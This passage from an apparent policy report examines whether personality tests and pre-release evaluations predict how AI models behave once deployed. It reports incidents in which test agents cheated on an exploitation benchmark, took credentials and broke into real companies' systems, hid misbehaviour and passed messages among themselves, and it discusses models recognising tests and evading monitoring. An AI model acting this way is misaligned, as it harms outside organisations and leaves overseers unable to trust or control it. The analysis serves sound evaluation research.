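The effect persisted when Fitz and colleagues varied the tone of the prompt, the order of the adjectives and the randomness of the answers. TruthfulQA accuracy averaged 80% under high conscientiousness and 67% under low conscientiousness, a large gap but much smaller than GPT-4.1's fall in the main experiment.

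### Inducing a trait is not forecasting from one

The experiment shows that a persona prompt changes both a model's questionnaire answers and its test results. Because the prompt causes both changes, the experiment does not show whether the answers predict the results when there is no persona.

Without a persona, models that rated themselves more conscientious showed little tendency to do better on TruthfulQA. The rank correlation across the five models is only 0.1, and DeepSeek-V3 came second on the test despite giving itself the lowest conscientiousness rating. Five models are far too few to settle whether a model's default profile predicts its behaviour, but these results provide no evidence that it does.

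The scores also poorly predict how different prompts affect the same model. Fitz and colleagues gave GPT-4.1 another persona with low conscientiousness, low agreeableness and high extraversion. The model rated its own conscientiousness almost the same as when it was prompted for low conscientiousness alone.

| GPT-4.1's persona | Conscientiousness score | TruthfulQA | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.05 | 83.2% | 84.6% |
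| High conscientiousness | 5.00 | 83.2% | 84.5% |
| Neither high nor low | 3.00 | 88.4% | 84.4% |
| Low conscientiousness | 1.10 | 44.4% | 67.8% |
| Low conscientiousness, low agreeableness, high extraversion | 1.17 | 74.2% | 83.7% |

The last two rows have nearly identical conscientiousness scores but differ by 30 points on TruthfulQA. One possible reason is that the longer description contained proportionally fewer words about carelessness. The top of the scale is misleading too, because in all five models the moderate persona was more truthful than the highly conscientious one.

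Fitz and colleagues recommend default system prompts that encourage high conscientiousness. Their results do not clearly support this, since such a prompt left GPT-4.1's truthfulness unchanged and slightly lowered it in Llama 4 Maverick and DeepSeek-V3. Their advice to repeat safety tests under hostile personas is better supported. If an agency's users or contractors can write system prompts, the agency should know whether a few adjectives in a prompt can halve a model's accuracy.

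### Training on personality statements

Training can change a model more permanently than a prompt can. In *Efficient Safety Alignment of Language Models via Latent Personality Traits*, Merzouk, Smyth and colleagues (2026) trained small open models on 66 statements from a public collection of personality questions. The statements concern conscientiousness, agreeableness and emotional stability, and none mentions weapons, drugs or other dangerous requests. In the main version, the models learned to respond to undesirable statements such as "I insult people" with "I do not agree with this statement".

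Just training the model to give that reply would probably have had little effect on anything else. The researchers therefore used latent adversarial training, which works on a model's activations, the numbers it computes internally while processing text. At each step, a program searches for a small change to the activations that would push the model towards agreeing with the bad statement, then adjusts the weights so that the model disagrees despite the change. After many repetitions, the disagreement should be hard to undo.

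On Qwen3-8B, this training reduced the success rate of harmful requests to nearly zero, whether they were made directly or through five kinds of jailbreak, which are methods of getting round a model's refusals. It took minutes on a single processor and used 75 times fewer examples than the standard version of the method, which trains on harmful prompts. It also worked on Llama 3 8B, though the standard version did slightly better against some attacks on that model. The researchers stopped after 30 steps because Qwen3-8B started to lose general ability beyond that point.

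Merzouk and colleagues propose that a model represents good character and the avoidance of harm in overlapping ways, so that strengthening one strengthens the other. But every training answer in the main version was a refusal to agree, so the model may instead have learned to resist leading prompts in general. The share of harmless but suspicious-looking requests that it refused rose from 53% to 66%, which fits this explanation. It cannot be refusing indiscriminately, because it refused far fewer of those requests than the standard version, which refused 99%. Training another copy to reject false statements about an unrelated subject, such as geography, would help to show whether the personality content matters.

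Whichever explanation is right, Merzouk and colleagues' main results compare copies of a model before and after training, so they show the effect of changing a model rather than whether its profile predicts its behaviour. A forecasting study would give the questionnaire to many models that had not had this training and check whether those with better scores resisted more attacks.

The method also creates a problem for anyone who tests models with questionnaires, because a model trained to reject "I insult people" will also reject it in a personality test. In this case the training also made the model safer, but another developer could train on the same public statements by simpler means and improve its model's answers without making the model safer. An agency that uses a public inventory should ask whether the developer trained on it, or write new statements that no developer has seen.

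### Models, prompts and single answers

An agency might use a personality score to help choose between models, choose between prompts for one model, or predict how a model will answer a particular question. A score could help with one of these tasks but not the others.

Kocielnik et al. and Fitz et al. both average each model's behaviour over a batch of questions or choices, so neither tests forecasts of single answers. Even an accurate average would be of limited help in making such forecasts. If a model gives way to 17% of challenges, the best guess for any one challenge is that it won't give way, and that guess will miss every case where it does, which are the cases that matter.

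Most of the evidence comes from comparing one model under different prompts or settings. In these comparisons, answers to specific questions sometimes predict behaviour, mainly when they remain in the conversation, but Big Five scores do not. The personas in Fitz and colleagues' experiment had large effects, but GPT-4.1 could behave very differently under two prompts that gave it almost the same conscientiousness score. An agency comparing a few system prompts would do better to test the model's behaviour under each one.

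Differences between models matter most to a buyer, but the evidence on them is thin. Kocielnik and colleagues suggest that self-reports may still be useful for selecting models. In their data, models that rated themselves as more neurotic took fewer risks on average in a card task. This was one of only two significant results among eight comparisons between a trait and a task. In the other, models that rated themselves as more open showed more bias, the opposite of what was expected.

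With 11 models, a simple correlation has to exceed about 0.60 to be statistically significant, far above the 0.20 typical of broad traits in people. A study would need about 190 independent models to have an 80% chance of detecting a correlation of 0.20, and about 33 to have the same chance of detecting one of 0.47, the human figure for specific intentions. Models from the same developer often share data and training methods, so they are not fully independent, and a study that included them would need a larger total. A buyer with three or four shortlisted models can measure their behaviour directly with much less effort.

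## Whether pre-release assessments predict problems in use

Even a buyer who measures a model's behaviour directly does so before deployment. Thousands of people will then use the model in ways that no tester chose, often with different safeguards. To learn whether an assessment predicts problems in use, someone has to record the prediction before release and count the problems that occur afterwards.

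### What a proper test would need

The tester has to record the profile, the model version and the rule that turns scores into a forecast before release, because after an incident it is easy to find some score that seems to have predicted it.

The tester also has to define an incident in advance. "Harmful output" is too vague, because one reader will count a rude letter and another only a leak of personal data. Whoever counts the incidents should not know the profiles.

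A fair comparison of incidents between models requires comparable exposure. If Model A causes ten incidents in ten million sessions and Model B causes four in one million, Model B has four times the incident rate, even though Model A has more incidents. If Model B can send email and Model A cannot, even the rates are not a fair comparison.

Finally, the study needs enough models. The usual test of a correlation, *r*, across *n* models calculates:

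*t* = *r* × √(*n* − 2) / √(1 − *r*²)

With ten models, a correlation must exceed 0.63 to be significant at the 5% level (*t* above 2.31). Even if the true correlation were 0.63, a study of ten models would fail to reach that level about half the time.

None of the Sandia, AISI or CAISI studies described above followed a set of models into public use and compared incidents with the models' earlier scores. An unpublished study that did so may exist, particularly at CAISI.

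### What a clean result and an alarm are worth

Serious incidents are rare, so they are hard to predict from a test of ordinary size. By the 3/*n* rule from the first section, after 1,000 runs without an incident the true rate could still be as high as about 0.3%, or 3,000 incidents in a million runs. The tester would need about 300,000 runs without an incident to lower that limit to one in 100,000.

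The rarity of problems also means that most alarms are false. Suppose that 5% of deployments go badly, and a test flags 80% of those and 20% of the rest. The table shows the results for 1,000 deployments.

| | Goes badly | Goes well | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alarm | 40 | 190 | 230 |
| No alarm | 10 | 760 | 770 |
| Total | 50 | 950 | 1,000 |

Only 40 of the 230 alarms are correct, or about 17%. The test is still informative, because the probability of a bad deployment is 5% before testing, 17% after an alarm and 1.3% after a pass. An agency that rejected every flagged model would prevent 40 bad deployments but also turn away 190 good ones. That is justified only if a bad deployment does more than about five times as much harm as a needless rejection.

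The three inputs here are invented. A validation study is how someone would find the real ones.

### Forecasting from samples of real conversations

The closest thing to such a study comes from a developer, OpenAI. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) forecast how the company's models would behave and then checked the forecasts against real use.

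The method starts with conversations that people had with the previous model, stripped of identifying details. The researchers pick user messages at random and delete everything after them. The unreleased model then writes the next reply to each message. Another model, GPT-5 Thinking, grades the replies for 20 kinds of misbehaviour. Eleven concern forbidden content, such as harassment, and most of the other nine are forms of dishonesty, such as inventing the result of a web search. The rate at which the grader flags replies is the forecast for the released model. After release, the researchers run the same grader on the new model's real replies.

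The study covered about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations with four models in the GPT-5 series, from August 2025 to March 2026. It left out business accounts, conversations with attached files, and software that calls the model directly. Most of a government agency's use would fall into those categories.

This forecast needs no theory of the model's character. The rate of a behaviour in use is a sum over all the situations that users create:

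rate in use = sum of (share of use in a situation × chance of the behaviour in that situation)

To predict how often a model will misbehave in use, a tester with only a trait score, such as conscientiousness, would have to infer from it the chance of misbehaviour in every situation, and that chance can change a great deal with the prompt. A random sample of real conversations contains each situation about as often as it occurs in use, so the share of replies flagged as misbehaviour estimates the overall rate, even if the model misbehaves much more with some kinds of request than with others. However, the forecast holds only for that mix of conversations and does not explain the behaviour.

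### How the forecasts compared with what happened

In the most careful test, Williams and colleagues registered forecasts for GPT-5.4 on 6 March 2026, before its release. They then improved their method and registered new forecasts on 20 April, the day before anyone on the team looked at the outcomes. The team therefore made the revised forecasts without knowing the results, though not entirely before release. After seeing the outcomes, the team corrected two errors, and both corrections made the method look worse.

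The table gives some of the best and worst forecasts, as flagged replies per 100,000.

| Behaviour | GPT-5.2 in use | Forecast for GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.4 in use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misstating or inventing tool results | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Asking for needless confirmation | 45.0 | 22.6 | 17.6 |
| Helping with violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Encouraging emotional reliance | 12.6 | 10.6 | 32.1 |
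| Stating facts that its own reasoning treats as untrue | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| "Calculator hacking" | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

In calculator hacking, the model uses its web browser to do arithmetic while behaving as if it had run a search. The forecast was too low by a factor of 21, the largest error in the study.

Across three releases and 20 behaviours, forecasts and observed rates had a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale. A forecast can achieve a high correlation just by reflecting which behaviours are common and which are rare, because some are a hundred times more common than others in every version. For GPT-5.4, the published rates give a correlation of about 0.88 for the forecasts and about 0.87 for a guess that it would behave exactly like GPT-5.2.

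Williams and colleagues predicted that their forecasts would beat this guess, but the results did not support that prediction (*p* = 0.66). The forecast was better for 11 of the 20 behaviours, about what would be expected by chance. On this evidence, an agency that already knew how the current version behaved would have gained little on average from the simulation.

The forecasts were more useful for predicting which way a rate would move. Among behaviours whose rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, they got the direction right 84% of the time. OpenAI's older method uses difficult prompts that earlier models had handled badly. In the 13 such changes where the two methods could be compared, the simulation was right in 12 and the difficult prompts in 7. However, nobody knows in advance which rates will change that much, and the gap was smaller across all 27 comparable cases, where the simulation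 was right in 20 and the difficult prompts in 16.

The researchers attribute most of the largest errors to differences between the simulated setup and the live one. When they removed that source of error from the GPT-5.4 comparison, the worst remaining forecast was off by a factor of about 2.5. Some of the errors may therefore be fixable, which could be tested on the next release. Forecasting will still be difficult, because the rate of a typical behaviour varied more from week to week under one model than between successive models. OpenAI changed system prompts during those weeks, which may explain part of the variation.

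The forecast and the outcome also depend on the same grader, so if it overlooks a kind of deception, that deception will be missing from both figures and they will still agree. A flagged reply does not necessarily mean that a user was harmed. Because the study covers three releases by one developer, it cannot show whether the method would rank competing products correctly.

The method cannot reliably detect very rare failures. A disaster that occurs once in ten million conversations has about a 10% chance of appearing in a sample of one million. The researchers suggest oversampling risky conversations and correcting for this afterwards, but have not yet done so.

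A government tester could use the same method without a developer's private records. Williams and colleagues tried it on WildChat, a public collection of conversations that volunteers had with older ChatGPT models in 2023 and 2024. The average error rose from a factor of 1.75 to 2.44, and the forecasts were right about which of two models behaved better 64% of the time, which is weak but better than chance. The conversations were at least a year old, so an agency with recent records of its own staff's requests might do better.

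### The Hugging Face intrusion

In July 2026, agents built on OpenAI models broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The break-in happened during OpenAI's internal tests, with reduced safeguards, and not in public use. The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test of finding and exploiting software flaws, and were looking for ways to cheat on it, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026).

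Testers had already published warnings about GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved. On 26 June, METR (2026), an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, reported a higher rate of detected cheating for Sol than for any public model it had run on the same test software. In one task, Sol extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. METR also noted that Sol concealed misbehaviour.

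OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), the safety report released with the model on 9 July, gave another warning two days before agents began running commands on Hugging Face's servers. OpenAI had simulated its own programmers using Sol, with another model imitating the responses of their tools. From these simulations, it forecast that Sol would take seriously unwanted actions, such as disabling monitoring systems, more often than GPT-5.5, though still rarely. Monitoring of real internal use showed an increase of similar size. The forecast was partly successful, but it was not fully independent of the outcome because some simulated sessions started from records of an early version of Sol.

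One case OpenAI described looks, in hindsight, like a smaller version of what happened in July. When a job could not read its files, Sol searched hidden caches for login credentials and copied them to another machine without permission. In July, agents found Hugging Face credentials on the internet and used them to get in.

But Sol was a minor participant. It reproduced one exploit and copied some private test data into a public dataset, while another model, which OpenAI calls Internal Model 1, did most of the damage. OpenAI never intended to release that model, so a pre-release assessment of Sol could not have covered it. The warnings about Sol described the right kind of behaviour but did not predict the intrusion.

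Earlier behaviour of the same kind was a better predictor. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that a team at OpenAI noticed in late May that agents were leaving each other messages on an improvised board and reaching the internet without permission. A monitoring tool raised an alert on 27 June, and staff on call decided the test did not need to stop. The company later found that agents had increasingly probed their surroundings during training and had sometimes been rewarded for it.

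The test conditions also mattered. ExploitGym has 898 tasks, 198 of which no OpenAI model had solved before the incident. Those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. Agents with no honest way to succeed kept looking for ways to cheat. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) estimates that about 1,200 agents were involved, but because they copied each other's methods, the incident is statistically closer to one event than to 1,200 independent ones.

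After the July incident, OpenAI built a test of how readily a model attacks infrastructure during ExploitGym. By the company's own figures, the rate of attacks could fall more than a hundredfold when the model ran with the software and system prompt of the public ChatGPT. Even a much smaller drop would make the incident a poor basis for estimating the risk to customers. A test of the public product would also have given little warning of what happened inside the laboratory.

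### Anthropic's three breaches

After OpenAI disclosed its part in the intrusion, Anthropic reviewed 141,006 of its own test runs in which a model could have reached the internet. The company's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that its models gained unauthorised access to three organisations' systems in six of those runs. These breaches also occurred during tests, not in public use.

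Three models were taking hacking exercises run with an outside partner. The prompt described the exercises as a simulation with no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open. The models differed in how they reacted to signs that their targets were real.

- Opus 4.7 attacked a real company whose web address matched the name of the fictional target. It recognised in all four runs that the system was real, and carried on.
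- Mythos 5 published a malicious software package in a public registry, where 15 real systems downloaded and ran it. It had noted that this would be wrong on the real internet, then persuaded itself that it was still in a simulation.
- An unreleased research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application. It stopped when it concluded that the target was real.

Anthropic warns against drawing strong conclusions from a comparison of three separate incidents. Each model faced a different exercise, so the order may reflect the circumstances as much as the models. The company also argues that the breaches were closer to an operational failure than a failure of the models' values, and that the safeguards on its public products would have blocked them. The misconfiguration explains how the models reached the internet, but not why Opus 4.7 continued after recognising that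 a system was real. A propensity test should look for that conduct.

In its account, Anthropic does not compare the breaches with any earlier forecast. The earliest breaches date from April, and AISI's findings on Opus 4.7 and Mythos 5 came out in July or later, so the findings cannot count as predictions of those breaches.

Six runs in 141,006 is about one in 23,500, so a reviewer who read 1,000 randomly chosen transcripts would have had a 4% chance of finding any of the six. But the risk was uneven across exercises, and four of the six runs came from the one with the unlucky company name. A reviewer who knew which exercises were faulty could have found the problem far sooner.

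The breaches also show why a validation study must define its incidents carefully. *Anthropic AI Models Breach Security During Testing, Prompting Safety Overhaul* (2026), an AI-generated entry in the OECD's incident monitor, treats them as harm caused by an AI system, which is reasonable because they affected outsiders. But these breaches happened during testing, so a researcher who compared pre-release profiles with outcomes from such a list would be mixing faults in test environments with problems in products. Meta has also reported that a model hacked real systems during pre-deployment testing.

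### When a model recognises the test

Predicting a model's behaviour in use from its behaviour in tests means assuming that it will behave the same way in both. That assumption may fail if the model recognises that it is being tested, which is called evaluation awareness, because it may then behave better than it would in use.

Williams and colleagues gave GPT-5.2 full transcripts of its own sessions and asked it to classify each as a test or real use. It classified at least 98.9% of the transcripts in every group of conventional tests as tests, often because of obvious clues such as exam-style questions. It misclassified 5.4% of real conversations as tests. In tests of misconduct, the model mentioned how it would be graded or monitored in its written reasoning in 62% to 76% of samples, compared with 0.12% in real use.

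Simulated deployments came much closer to real ones. On all three measures, the rate of awareness was within a factor of 2.6 of the rate in real use. This is a strong argument for the method, but GPT-5.2 was continuing conversations it had originally taken part in. A new model would be continuing conversations that contain another model's replies, and might notice the change of style.

A test can lose all its predictive value if models recognise it. In the false-alarm example, suppose that models which will later go badly learn to recognise the test, so that it flags 20% of them instead of 80%. It then flags good and bad models equally often, and a model that passes has a 5% chance of going badly, the same as before the test.

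Evaluations that find little misconduct become harder to interpret as models improve. METR was somewhat reassured by Sol's cheating, because misconduct that is easy to see suggests that OpenAI's monitoring would also catch worse behaviour. If a later model misbehaved much less, METR would worry that it had learned to evade detection. Testers need access to the developer's internal systems to distinguish a model that behaves better from one that hides its misconduct better, and a normal pre-release evaluation does not provide that access.

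Models can also mistake real use for a test. Mythos 5 concluded that the real internet was a simulation, partly because its systems showed a date in 2026. GPT-5.2 took 5.4% of real conversations for tests, which suggests that such errors are not unusual. If a model behaves worse when it believes nothing is real, these errors will cause some misconduct in use.

### A warning that prevents its own check

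Reuters, citing the *Wall Street Journal*, reported in September 2026 that OpenAI had shelved the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October, after the model did not reliably stay within its authorised limits in internal tests. If the tests correctly predicted problems in use, the decision protected the public. But without a release, nobody can check that prediction against what happens in use.

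The same thing happens whenever a developer acts on a test. In the example with 1,000 deployments, withholding every flagged model would leave 770 in use, of which 10 would go badly. An outsider would see a good safety record but could not tell whether the test had stopped 40 bad deployments or only 230 harmless ones. Any later study would also lack the models with the worst scores, which it needs most. Adding safeguards in response to a warning has a similar but milder effect, because the product in use is no longer the one the tester assessed.

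A developer that withholds a model can still recover some of the lost evidence by letting a small, supervised group use it, or by running it on copies of real tasks and discarding the output. Neither method would reproduce the variety of public use, but either could show that the forecast was wrong.

### What an agency checks: the Grok pilot

Lawrence Livermore began piloting xAI's chatbot Grok at the end of June 2025. FedScoop's *An Energy Department-run national lab is piloting xAI’s Grok* reports that staff used it to answer general questions, summarise information and create documents. In July, Grok posted racist and antisemitic comments, a failure that occurred in public use, unlike the breaches at OpenAI and Anthropic.

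The details of the pilot come from the *DOE AI Use Case Inventory*, the Department of Energy's list of its AI projects, which it compiled under a White House budget office memorandum. The 2025 edition lists the pilot's pre-deployment testing and impact assessment as still in progress. Staff were therefore using Grok before the department had finished the checks meant to come first.

This was not necessarily reckless, since a pilot is one way to learn how a tool behaves and summarising general information is a fairly low-risk use. But it is unclear from "in progress" whether anyone was measuring Grok's behaviour, its accuracy, or only the security of the connection. The public posts also came from a different setting, and the version at Livermore may have had another system prompt, so the laboratory would have needed results from its own setup to judge whether the July episode was relevant.

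Cost may discourage agencies from having models tested. An agency can buy access to Grok for 42 cents under a government-wide agreement, so even a day of testing costs far more than the product. Livermore is better placed than most to do this testing because it helped develop TrustLLM and has studied how compression changes a model's behaviour. It could take 3,000 of its staff's past requests, have Grok answer them again under the system prompt the laboratory intends to use, and have people check the answers. If they found no serious errors, the rate of serious errors on similar requests would probably be no higher than about 0.1%.
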